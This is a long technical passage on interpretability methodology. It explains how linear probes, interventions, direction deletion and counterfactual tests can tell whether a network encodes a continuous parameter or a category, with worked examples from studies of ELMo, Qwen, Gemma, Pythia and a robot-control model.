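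For linear probes on ELMo, with word vectors as the baseline, the older comparison gave 0.20 bits about part of speech for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline from layer 1 to layer 2 was therefore in information that the word vectors already contained. Hewitt and Liang had suspected this when they compared the selectivity of the two layers. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar pattern for part of speech across the twelve layers of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, but conditioning did not change the trends for named entities and sentiment.

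### Conditional probing on the integers

An experimenter who uses the true magnitude as the baseline can't detect a category label in h when the target is "50 or more". A linear probe can already find that threshold from the magnitude alone, so the gain from h will be zero even if h contains a perfect category label.

A category that is harder to compute makes a better target. For "between 40 and 60", a linear probe given only the magnitude does barely better than guessing and leaves about 0.74 bits of uncertainty. The joint probe removes all of that uncertainty if h has a direction for the label, and none if h only encodes the magnitude linearly again. For "prime", the magnitude-only probe leaves 0.81 bits.

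A positive result shows that h has the label, or something a linear probe can turn into the label, in a form that is easier to decode than the baseline's. A dedicated category would remove all 0.74 bits for "between 40 and 60", but so would a curved code that contains both θ and θ², or a code with a separate position for each integer. Leaving some integers out of the training data would expose the separate positions. The experimenter can detect a curve by trying other bands, such as "between 20 and 40", because a curve helps equally with all of them, unlike a dedicated label for "between 40 and 60".

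The baseline can also be too strong. If the experimenter supplies the magnitude as a one-hot code, a linear probe can learn any label for each integer in its training data, so the gain from h is zero for every category. The result therefore depends on the form of the baseline as well as on the family of probes.

The regression team can run the test in the other direction, predicting the magnitude with the category as the baseline. The category alone gives an R² of 0.75. If adding h raises it to 0.97, h contains magnitude information beyond "50 or more", though an h that encoded only six size classes would produce about the same gain.

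A null result in this direction is weak evidence that h contains only the category. The circular code specifies every integer exactly, yet a linear regression of θ on the category and h together has an R² of 0.75, exactly the same as for the category alone. The integers θ and θ + 50 are at opposite points of the circle, so any coefficient on h that helps to order the integers from 0 to 49 orders those from 50 to 99 backwards, and the two effects cancel. Separate regressions for the two halves avoid this and explain about 99% of the variance within each. So a team that finds no gain should try other forms of probe before concluding that h lacks θ.

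### Moving the boundary

A shifted-boundary test retrains the same type of probe on the same activations, but with the dividing line moved to an arbitrary place. If "60 or more" is as easy to decode as "50 or more", a code for magnitude is enough to explain the original result. This control is much closer to the real task than random labels are, because it keeps the order of the integers, which random labels destroy.

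The table shows the accuracy (%) that a probe would reach at each of four boundaries. As before, the noisy magnitude is off by 5 for every integer.

| Boundary | Always guessing the commoner label | h contains only "50 or more" | h contains a noisy magnitude | h contains both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 60 | 60 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| 75 | 75 | 75 | 95 | 95 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 95 |

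A pure category code is easy to recognise, because accuracy falls by one point for each integer that the boundary moves, until the probe does no better than guessing. With a noisy magnitude, accuracy is the same everywhere. (Accuracy at 90 looks respectable for every code because guessing already scores 90%, so experimenters should report the baseline for each boundary or balance the classes.)

The last two columns differ only at 50, and only because the magnitude is noisy. If h encoded the magnitude exactly, a probe would score 100% at every boundary whether or not h also contained a category label. Equal scores therefore support the claim that magnitude suffices, but they don't show that the network lacks a category.

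If a probe decodes the real boundary more easily than the shifted ones, the reason may be that the written first digit always determines whether a number is 50 or more, but not always whether it is 43 or more. Boundaries at 30, 40, 60 and 70 would be fairer controls, since they also depend only on the first digit.

Pagani and colleagues came close to this test in their study of a time-series model. They chose all seven frequency boundaries themselves, and the codes in the decoder blocks were short for every one. Training is unlikely to have singled out all seven boundaries, so a graded representation of frequency is the more natural explanation.

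### Stretching and compression

A category can also affect the distances between activations. If the network has a category boundary at 50, the step from 49 to 50 should change h more than the step from 72 to 73. Psychologists call the corresponding effect in people categorical perception. In 1957, Alvin Liberman and colleagues found that speakers of American English could tell a "ba" from a "da" more easily than they could tell apart two versions of "ba", even when the physical difference was the same.

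Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal explain why a system that learns to categorise should develop this pattern. They consider a code made up of many noisy units and show that the code loses the least information about the category when it minimises

½ ∫ [F_cat(θ) / F_code(θ)] p(θ) dθ

F_code, the Fisher information introduced earlier, measures how sharply the code changes with θ. F_cat measures how sharply the probability of each category changes with θ, and p(θ) is how common each value of θ is. Where F_cat is large, a small F_code loses more information about the category, so an efficient code is most sensitive near the category boundary. The ability to tell θ from θ + δ is proportional to δ√F_code, so it should peak there too.

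In the earlier example of a noisy reading with a standard deviation of 10, F_cat is about 50 times as large at a reading of 50 as at a reading of 80. If all readings are equally common and the code has a fixed total of F_code to spread over them, the cost is lowest when F_code is proportional to the square root of F_cat. This makes the code about seven times as sensitive at 50 as at 80, but it is still sensitive at 80. Stretching near a boundary is therefore evidence that categorisation shaped the code, but not that the code has discarded the magnitude, as it would in neural collapse, where compression within categories is complete.

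Animal experiments use the same small, even steps between two categories. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal cite a 2001 study by David Freedman and colleagues, who showed monkeys a series of images that gradually changed from a dog into a cat. They base a two-layer model on this study and several others. In the first layer, many cells together carry the information about the category, but no single cell fully identifies it. In the second, which appears to make the decision, individual cells respond to a single category. If this model is right, a researcher could find a stretched code for the parameter in one part of the brain and something close to a hard category in the next.

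Morphed images have an advantage over numbers because the experimenter decides where one category ends, whereas the line between 9 and 10 is built into the way people write numbers. The experimenter can divide the same images along a different line, retrain the animal, and see whether the stretched region moves.

This is the main problem with Cacioli's study, which found a jump in the distances between activations at that line in six language models. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as large as the average step elsewhere. Around 15, where the number of digits does not change, the ratio was between 0.92 and 1.07.

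The table shows the range, across the six models, of the average gain in rank correlation when Cacioli added a jump to the description of the distances.

| Where the jump was placed | Gain from adding the jump |
|---|---|
| 10, numbers from 4 to 20 | 0.023 to 0.087 |
| 15, numbers from 11 to 19 | Negative in all six models |
| 100, numbers from 70 to 130 | 0.162 to 0.476 |
| 150, numbers from 130 to 170 | 0.012 to 0.042 |
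| 22 °C, temperatures from −20 to 100 °C | −0.069 to −0.009 |

The control ranges serve the same purpose for distances as a shifted boundary does for accuracy, and they are good evidence that 10 and 100 are special. The larger gain at 100 is harder to interpret because the description without a jump fitted much worse there (best correlation of 0.14 to 0.44, against 0.60 to 0.93 around 10), which left more room for a jump to improve the fit.

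The temperature condition tested whether the everyday distinction between hot and cold would produce a jump when the written form of the number did not change. Adding a jump at 22 °C made the fit worse, and Cacioli concludes that knowledge of a category was not enough to produce one. The evidence for this is limited because, as Cacioli acknowledges, hot and cold have no sharp dividing line. The size of the jump was also fixed in advance, and in the number ranges it was larger than any difference between two numbers on the same side of the line, so adding it could have made the fit worse even if a smaller jump was present. In four of the six models, adding the jump worsened the fit less at 22 °C than at a control line of 43 °C, so there may be a weak effect, although the control covered a narrower range of temperatures.

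A regression that estimates the size of the jump avoids this problem. For the line at 10, adding the jump to the regression explained a further 5% to 27% of the variance in distance, depending on the model. The same regression on the temperatures would be a better test of whether hot and cold matter.

The cause of the jump at 10 is also uncertain. Four of the models use more tokens for "10" than for "9". The two Llama models use a single token for each and still showed a jump, so the jump doesn't require a change in the number of tokens. But "10" has one more character than "9", and the average gains for the Llama models, 0.023 and 0.032, were the smallest of the six.

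In another control, Cacioli replaced the numbers with 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". When the prompt gave their order, adding a jump partway along the list improved the fit by 0.004 to 0.017. Cacioli treats this as a weak categorical effect, but the prompt did not divide the list into categories, so gains of this size may come from the method. The gain of 0.023 in one of the Llama models is only slightly larger.

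The jump also did not depend on whether a model could name the category. All six models showed the jump, but only Gemma and Qwen changed their answers near 10 when asked whether numbers had one digit or two. This supports Cacioli's view that the jump comes from the written form of the numbers. For the integers from 0 to 99, a researcher should compare the step from 49 to 50 with the steps from 39 to 40 and from 59 to 60, which change the first digit in the same way.

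### Letting the method choose the target

Both teams chose a variable before they trained their probes. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, proposes a method called the Manifold Probe, which needs the value of θ for each input but finds out for itself which functions of θ are easy to decode. It looks for a function f and a linear probe that agree as closely as possible, by minimising

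Σ (f(θᵢ) − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(θ)² dθ

The first penalty keeps the probe's coefficients w small, and the second keeps f smooth. The function must have mean zero and variance one, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution. After finding one function, the method searches for another uncorrelated with it, and continues until the new functions fail on held-out data. A second regression then finds the direction in h that corresponds to each function.

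On a straight code for the integers, the method would find only magnitude. On a circular code, it would find a sine and a cosine. If h contained only "50 or more", it would find a single function that was low up to 49 and high from 50. This compares the parameter and the category more fairly than fitting one regression and one classifier, but it isn't entirely neutral, because the smoothness penalty counts against sharp steps. A hard category would tend to come out as a gradual S-shape unless the penalty selected from the data was very small.

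Modell applied the probe to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using two datasets that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected. One contained 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the other contained 17,381 places in the United States. For the works, the best function was almost identical to the release year. For the places, the best function was easier to decode than either latitude or longitude, the coordinates that Gurnee and Tegmark had chosen.

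The probe also found other functions, which are hard to interpret individually because any rotation of them describes the same curve or surface. Modell therefore used a standard technique, Varimax, to choose a rotation in which each function is close to zero for most inputs. The five rotated functions for time roughly separated the decades, and many of the 32 for places each corresponded to a US state.

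Varimax could produce this result without categories, because it favours functions that are active over a short range. Five such functions covering 70 years would each be active for roughly 14 years even if the model had a smooth code with no decades in it. Gurnee and colleagues' character-counting features looked the same but came from a continuous curve. One could check whether periods such as 1955 to 1964 are as easy to separate as the calendar decades. The states are more persuasive evidence of categories because their borders are irregular, though neighbouring places also share other properties that could group them.

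Modell also added the learned vectors for particular years to the model's activations, and the release dates the model gave moved towards those years. This suggests that the curve affects the output, but a model that worked with decades could respond similarly.

Another approach replaces the activations with a small set of symbols. A vector quantiser learns a list of reference vectors without labels and assigns each activation to the nearest one. If a network had a few natural categories, they might appear as symbols.

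However, a quantiser will produce symbols from any code. Suppose h contains the magnitude along a straight line and the quantiser has eight symbols. It will divide the integers into eight ranges of about 12.5 each, with one dividing line at 50, which a researcher could easily mistake for a category boundary. With seven symbols, 50 would lie in the middle of a range. If the activations formed two tight clusters, the line between 49 and 50 would remain whatever the number of symbols, so researchers should repeat the analysis with several symbol counts.

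Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, applied an eight-symbol quantiser to V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict the hidden parts of videos, using 48 short videos of five activities, including archery, bowling and marching. Each video received the most common symbol among its small patches. Nearly all archery videos, about 90% of bowling videos and 70% of marching videos received the same symbol. Liu concludes that the model represents different activities as graded variations on a shared core, not as separate categories.

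The numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. There were at most ten videos of each activity, so the difference between archery and bowling may come down to a single video. Liu reports a p-value of about 0.0001 for it, but at these frequencies that would require well over a hundred independent videos of each. From the symbol shares, the symbol gives about 0.05 bits about whether a video shows archery or bowling, and 0.17 bits for archery or marching, out of a possible 1 bit. (The paper's figures, 0.036 and 0.117 bits, match these if its logarithms were natural ones.)

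The quantiser may also have helped to create the shared core. It first passes the activations through a projection whose training rewards moving vectors closer to their symbols. Within 200 steps, the average squared distance had fallen by a factor of more than 80. The projection could achieve this by discarding differences present in V-JEPA 2. Liu acknowledges that quantisation tends to force data into clusters and that eight symbols may be too few. Forced clustering can make a continuous code look categorical, and having too few symbols can hide real categories.

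### Posteriors and copied inputs

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they test whether a brain or network represents its own uncertainty. A posterior is the probability distribution over an unknown quantity, given the evidence. It is a function of the input, just as "50 or more" is a function of magnitude, so a flexible probe can compute it from any representation that preserves the input.

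In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (2016), Orhan and Ma argued that ordinary networks learn to encode posteriors. They trained a network to estimate a quantity from two noisy cues, froze its hidden layer and connected that layer to a larger network that also received a third cue. To combine all three cues well, the larger network needed information about how reliable the first two were. It performed almost optimally, so the frozen layer must have preserved this information.

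Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, point out that a layer that merely copied its input would pass the same test. They propose that a layer represents a posterior only if it contains enough information to recover the posterior and has discarded input details that don't affect it. They test this with two probes, one that predicts the posterior and one that reconstructs the input.

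Kalburge and Lengyel's first experiments used input from two groups of 50 simulated neurons. The overall strength of each group's response varied from trial to trial, and stronger responses were more reliable. Networks with 200 hidden units learned to estimate either one quantity that affected both groups or the sum of two separate quantities. Kalburge and Lengyel compared these networks with two benchmarks: a network that copied its input and an artificial code that contained only the posterior.

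The probes recovered the posterior fairly well from the trained networks, but they also reconstructed the input about as well as they did from the copying network. The main exception came when the networks were given levels of reliability outside their training range. The networks then discarded some of the input, but they also behaved as if uncertainty were constant from trial to trial.

Recurrent networks trained to track a moving quantity discarded some of their past input, though less than the optimal method would. They tracked the quantity accurately, but the posterior was harder to decode from them than from either benchmark, and it became harder to decode during training. Good performance was therefore not enough to show that a network represented a posterior.

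The two teams could use the same design. They would construct one set of activations containing only magnitude and another containing only "50 or more", add realistic noise to both, and train the same probes on both sets and on layer 12. If the layer 12 probes decoded the category well and their within-category score matched that of the category-only activations, the network would have discarded the magnitude. If their within-category score matched that of the magnitude-only activations, magnitude alone would explain the category team's result.

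Kalburge and Lengyel also define a weaker standard, under which a layer may keep other details of the input as long as a linear probe can isolate the posterior. This standard is a less useful test. In the task with a single quantity, a linear probe could recover the posterior even from the copying network. In the task with a sum, the trained networks came closer to the standard than the copying network did, but no closer than untrained networks. The category "50 or more" has the same problem, since a linear probe can isolate it from any straight code for magnitude.

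The stronger standard is probably too strict for a whole layer of a language model. By the injectivity theorem, h almost always preserves the entire prompt, so a network that computed a clean category and based its answer on it would still fail the standard. Kalburge and Lengyel apply their requirement to particular groups of neurons, not to a whole brain, because early sensory areas inevitably preserve the input. For a language model, the equivalent would be the part of h that later layers use to produce the answer, but a probe trained on all of h cannot identify that part.

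## Interventions that separate the parameter from the category

An experimenter can test whether later layers use a particular part of h by changing that part while the network is running and checking whether the output changes. If later layers don't use that part, the output stays the same, however well a probe can decode it.

The usual method is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, then repeats one run with part of its activations replaced by the corresponding part from the other. To replace only what lies along one direction u, of length 1, they compute

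h′ = h + [u · (h_source − h)] u

where h_source comes from the other run. Everything at right angles to u keeps its original value. If u carried only magnitude, this would turn 72 into 88 and leave the wording and topic of the sentence alone.

### Edits that change both variables

An edit along a probe's direction usually changes the magnitude and the category together. Suppose layer 12 has a straight code, and the regression team pushes the activation for 30 along its probe's direction until the probe reads 70. The network now outputs "yes" when asked whether the number is at least 50. The category team's probe has the same direction, so that team could make the same edit and report that it had switched the category.

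The answer can flip at the same probe reading whether h contains the parameter or only the category, so the flip point does not distinguish the two cases. If h holds the parameter in a straight code and a later layer compares it with a threshold, the answer flips when the probe's reading passes 49.5. If h contains only the category, the regression probe reads 24.5 for the lower half and 74.5 for the upper half. Pushing an activation slowly from one state to the other takes it through points that never occur naturally, and a later layer that separates the two states at their midpoint will also flip the answer at 49.5.

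The edit may also miss the direction the network uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate and still pick out different directions.

### Three edits with different predictions

The edit from 30 to 45 described earlier is one way to separate the hypotheses, since it changes the magnitude within a category. In the upper half, the experimenter could change 72 to 88 along u and ask whether the number is larger than 80.

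A variant keeps the category but removes differences in magnitude within it, by setting the component along u to 24.5 for every integer below 50 and to 74.5 for every other integer. A network that uses only the category should perform as well as before, but one that uses the magnitude should no longer be able to compare 72 with 88.

If editing activations doesn't change the model's output, the edit may have been too weak. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) includes a check for this. Probes could decode a language model's eventual answer during its step-by-step reasoning, so the paper pushed activations at layer 20 towards a different answer. It also made the same kind of edit at the point where the model states its answer, where changing the answer should have been easiest. That edit changed the answer in none of 400 cases, so the paper drew no conclusion about whether the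 model uses what the probe decodes.

Another experiment compares the smallest edit that crosses the boundary, from 49 to 50, with a large one, from 10 to 90. If later layers use only the category, the two edits have the same effect on every output. If they use the magnitude, the small edit should barely affect outputs that vary gradually with magnitude, such as the network's estimate of what the coins are worth.

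The answer to "is it 50 or more?" is less informative here, because a sharp threshold in a later layer flips the answer under both hypotheses. With a soft threshold, such as one that gives the ideal confidence for readings with a standard deviation of 10, the probability of "yes" would rise only from 48% to 52%, whereas a clean stored category would raise it from near zero to near 100%.

The boundary is fixed in the running example, but in some tasks it depends on the context, so the category can change while the parameter stays the same. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) uses texts that switch language on a regular schedule. The parameter is a timer that tracks progress towards the next switch. At a timer value of 2, a switch is due if the period is three, but not if it is four. In Pythia-1.4B, the log-odds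 of switching at that value were 3.3 higher with a period of three than with a period of four. At a timer value of 1, when neither schedule calls for a switch, they were 0.8 lower.

Zhang and Marin-Llobet also estimated how the activations change when the timer goes from 1 to 2, and added this change at 490 sentence boundaries in each model. If later layers use the timer, the edit should raise the odds of switching by more when the period is three. A clean test would use a change estimated from texts with a period of four. In texts with a period of three, a switch also becomes due when the timer goes from 1 to 2, so the edit could add information that a switch is due as well as changing the timer.

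The most direct test puts the two variables in conflict. Suppose h has a direction u for magnitude and a separate direction d for "50 or more". The experimenter sets the magnitude to 30 and the category signal to "50 or more", and sees which one the output follows. Conditional probing and shifted boundaries can help find a candidate for d. The candidate must be at right angles to u, and the activation along it must not vary with magnitude inside a category. If no such direction exists, the test is impossible, but then there is little reason to believe in a separate linear category signal.

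| Edit | If later layers use the magnitude | If they use only the category |
|---|---|---|
| 72 becomes 88 | "Larger than 80?" changes to yes | No change |
| 49 becomes 50 | Much less effect on graded outputs than changing 10 to 90 | The same effect as changing 10 to 90 |
| Magnitude set to 30, category signal to "50 or more" | The output treats the number as 30 | The output treats the number as large |

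A network can also use both the parameter and the category, and the output in the conflict test would then depend on the strength of each signal. Both signals should therefore be as strong as they are in ordinary activations. Even then, h is in a state that the network never normally produces. *Refit the Probe* cites a 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues, who showed that an edit can change the output as if a feature had changed while acting through a normally dormant pathway.

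### How Qwen compares two numbers

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) uses interchange interventions to trace a case in which a language model turns a parameter into a category. The prompts asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, for the larger of two numbers, and it answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. The parameter is the pair of magnitudes, and the category is whether the first number is larger.

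Each test used two prompts that differed in one number, such as (99, 61) and (12, 61). Hindupur and colleagues copied part of the activations from the run on (99, 61) into the run on (12, 61), where the model would normally answer 61. When this worked, the model answered 12, not 99. The copied activations had changed which position the model treated as holding the larger number, and the model then gave the number written there in the (12, 61) prompt.

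To find directions to swap, they first tried principal components. Where these had little effect, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until swapping along it produces the intended answer. They trained each direction on 128 pairs of prompts and tested it on 400 others. When they used only 16 training pairs, one direction worked on all 16 but on only 69% of the test pairs, so this kind of search can overfit, just as a probe can.

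They describe the computation in four steps.

1. By layer 13, the model has encoded each number's magnitude along a direction at that number's own position in the text.
2. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first magnitude to the position of the second number. It arrives along its own direction, nearly at right angles to the direction for the second magnitude.
3. Neurons in layer 14 compare the two numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results into a comparison that covers the whole range.
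4. After layer 15, a single direction carries the answer as a binary value.

After the second step, the relevant part of h at the second number's position is

x = v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, v₁ and v₂ are the two directions, and f₁ and f₂ are functions that generally increase with the numbers, but not proportionally. The activations for different numbers also trace a curve, as they did in the character-count study, but a swap along one straight direction at the first number's position in layer 13 still produced the intended answer in 94% of tests.

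The table shows how often other swaps produced the intended answer (%). All of them took place at the second number's position.

| Part of the activations swapped | Prompts differ in the first number | Prompts differ in the second number |
|---|---|---|
| Direction for the first magnitude, in the attention head's output | 46.0 | 0 |
| Direction for the second magnitude, layer 13 | 0 | 79.0 |
| Plane containing both directions, before the layer 14 neurons | 81.0 | 94.8 |
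| Answer direction, after layer 15 | 100 | 65.5 |

The zeros are informative because the correct position changed in every test. If either magnitude direction had carried the result of the comparison, swapping it should have worked in both columns. Swapping the answer direction did work in both, although Hindupur and colleagues had trained that direction only on prompts that differed in the first number.

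Swapping the answer direction also comes close to the conflict test. The rest of the activation still came from the run on (12, 61), but the answer signal now indicated that the first number was larger, and the output followed the answer signal. The 100% score slightly overstates the evidence that the direction carries the category, because the direction was trained to have exactly this effect. The 65.5% score on the other kind of prompt is better evidence.

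Between the second and third steps, a linear probe can already decode whether the first number is larger. The activations lie on a plane with each number's magnitude along its own direction, so a straight line separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from the rest. The model makes the comparison with neurons in the next two layers instead of using that line.

Hindupur and colleagues ranked the 37,888 neurons in the two layers by their estimated effect on the answer. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, were among the top 20 for both kinds of prompt. Swapping the plane had much less effect when the researchers held these twelve neurons at their original values. A probe could therefore decode the category before the model had computed it.

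If the two teams had probed Qwen just before the layer 14 neurons, both would have succeeded, but the next step used the magnitudes. After layer 15, the category team's description would fit better because the later computation follows a binary answer, so both hypotheses are true of the same model at different layers.

The stages overlap slightly. Hindupur and colleagues used alignment search to find a direction for the second magnitude in layer 13, but the result partly encoded the outcome of the comparison, so they used a principal component instead. However, when only the first number differed, swapping the whole activation at the second number's position in layer 13 never changed the answer, so any trace of the comparison there was too weak to change it by itself.

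The researchers also studied prompts with three numbers. At the second and third numbers, the model computed a binary signal for whether that number was the largest so far. Swaps seldom changed the final answer with these prompts, so the researchers measured shifts in the model's preference between answers, which is weaker evidence.

Hindupur and colleagues claim that changing the directions is enough to change the answer, not that the model needs them. Without these directions, the model might solve the task another way. They also acknowledge that alignment search can find shortcuts, although the attention head and neurons they identified make a shortcut less likely here.

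Replacing the whole activation at the first number's position in layer 13 produced the intended answer in only 7% of tests, while replacing a single direction within it did so in 94%, a gap that calls for caution. The whole-activation swap may have failed because Qwen processes numbers digit by digit, and the swap left the first digit's own activations unchanged, creating a mismatch. But the gap could also arise if the single direction worked through a normally dormant pathway.

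The interventions also used numbers more than 10 apart, so they did not test the smallest step across the boundary, such as from (60, 61) to (62, 61), where a graded comparison and a binary answer would differ most.

### Deleting a direction

Many researchers delete the direction that a probe found, instead of swapping part of h, and measure how much performance drops. They take a large drop as a sign that the network needed the property, and no drop as a sign that it did not. *Refit the Probe* shows that neither conclusion follows unless the deletion has removed the property.

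Suppose h contains a yes-or-no label twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a newly trained probe decodes the label from the second copy without error. If later layers read the first copy, performance collapses even though h still contains the label. If they read the second copy, performance doesn't change, even though the model may need the label.

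The paper tested this on small networks trained on three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, tracking the order of three items as they are rearranged, and tracking the depth of nested brackets. Probes retrained after the deletion recovered their accuracy. In one network, a probe for odd or even scored 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after it. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced one network's accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe could still decode the depth perfectly.

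To remove the property more thoroughly, *Refit the Probe* trains a probe, deletes its direction, trains another on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe beats chance or the process reaches a limit. It then deletes all these directions at once in the running network. As a control, it deletes the same number of random directions, because removing many directions can cause damage regardless of what they encode.

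On the odd-or-even and rearrangement tasks, deleting one direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set removed 78% to 98% of the performance above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while deleting random sets of the same size removed less than 4%. Most of the performance above chance therefore depended on representations that had looked irrelevant.

The remaining combination averaged 46%, but results varied widely between training runs. In one run, removing 23 directions left a new probe at chance but did not reduce the network's performance, so that network did not need the linearly decodable information at that layer.

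*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, in a type of network that refines its answers over repeated steps, deleting features identified by probes had weak effects or effects similar to those of random deletions. This is evidence against a special role for those features, but given the results above, the models may still have needed the same information from other directions.

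Repeated deletion alone does not separate magnitude from category. On a straight code it removes both, as LEACE may have done in the time-series model, so both hypotheses predict a large drop. A better test would be to remove only the differences within each half, as in the earlier variant with 24.5 and 74.5, then train new regressions on each half separately and repeat the removal until those regressions fail. If the network could still compare 72 with 88 afterward, it would have to be using information that linear probes cannot read, or information from another layer or position.

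The layer where a property is easiest to decode may not be the layer where an edit matters most. On the bracket task, *Refit the Probe* fine-tuned Pythia-160M and found the highest probe accuracy, 98.8%, at layer 11. Deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy most at layer 7, by about 30 percentage points. The deletion removed only one direction, so it measures how sensitive a layer is to losing that direction, not whether the network needs the bracket depth there.

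*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a similar mismatch in Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model. A probe along one vision–language direction was informative across the early layers up to layer 15, but intervening along that direction had the largest effect at layer 5. Researchers who choose a layer by probe accuracy alone could therefore intervene at one where the edit has less effect.

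### What a probe reads and what drives the output

Even when a probe's direction affects the output, the components that contribute most to the probe may not cause that effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that detects whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to decompose its layer 20 activations into 16,384 features.

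They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "true" over "false" was to each. Only 12 of the top 100 features were the same on both lists, although chance would give fewer than one.

They then removed features in sets of 16 and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 12.1% of the answers. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe changed 6.1%, and removing random features changed 0.8%. But removing the most aligned features shifted the probe's reading about three times as much as removing the shared features did.

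The title suggests a sharper separation than the results support. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, more than any of these feature sets, so the direction affected the output. Another set of 16 features, chosen by how much they contributed to the probe's reading when active, changed 17.6%. A feature can align closely with a probe and still be inactive on most inputs. The study therefore mainly shows that a probe's coefficients alone are a poor guide to what the model uses. It covers one model, one layer and one main task.

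The two teams therefore can't rely on the coefficients of the "50 or more" probe in place of an edit. The probe could have a large coefficient on a clean category feature that later layers ignore, and a smaller one on a magnitude feature that the output depends on.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a stronger separation. They traced which features in earlier parts of a model contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's next token. For each prompt, they then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two traces.

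In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features specific to a toxicity probe lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features specific to the next token changed that token every time and lowered the probe's score by only 0.7. Across the four concepts tested in this model, removing token-specific features changed the next token 92% to 100% of the time.

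The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe's features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed a quarter of the tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing them barely changed the truthfulness score.

Palit and colleagues conclude that models represent a concept and produce their output through separate mechanisms. But a fair test of whether a network uses a property needs an output that depends on that property. The next token is a limited test because in most sentences it does not depend on whether the text is toxic. The probe's features might matter a great deal if the model had to say whether a comment was toxic. The two teams would have the same problem if they changed 72 to 88 and then checked whether the next word was still "coins".

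### Probes on counterfactual inputs

An experimenter can also change the input and check whether the probe's output changes as it should. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) combines this test with an edit to the activations. It studies π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction, and distinguishes three properties of a linear probe.

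- Weak decodability means that the probe predicts the quantity on new inputs of the same kind as its training data.
- Strong decodability means that the same probe still predicts it when the experimenter changes the inputs that the quantity depends on.
- Steerability means that editing the activations along the probe's direction makes the model act as it would if the quantity had really changed.

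Their parameter was task progress, defined as the share of time remaining until the robot finishes. A linear probe decoded it with an R² of 0.95. They then changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, while keeping the images and the robot's position the same. The probe's reading hardly changed, so it was probably relying on the images alone. With this probe, progress was weakly but not strongly decodable.

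Bhardwaj and colleagues trained another probe, at a later layer, on data that included examples with changed instructions, all labelled as zero progress. The new probe responded to the change of instruction, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. The researchers describe the labels as a proxy, since nobody knows how much progress the robot had made on a task it was not attempting. A probe could also fit these labels by detecting a mismatch between the instruction and the scene, which is a category, and predicting no progress whenever there is one.

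In all ten trials with a changed instruction, the robot reached for the original object. If the model did not respond to the changed word, the original probe, which did not respond to it either, may have tracked the model's own progress accurately. The probe's lack of response is a failure only if the probe is meant to measure progress on the instructed task rather than on the task the robot is carrying out.

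To test steerability, they edited the first layer to raise the probe's progress estimate by 0.2. Probes at later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. They conclude that progress is not steerable, but they tried only one direction, one layer and one size of edit. Since the later probes did not detect the edit, it may never have reached the computation they wanted to test.

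Strong decodability would not settle the dispute over the integers, because if the model encodes them along a straight line, both teams' probes would still give the correct output when the integer in the sentence changed.
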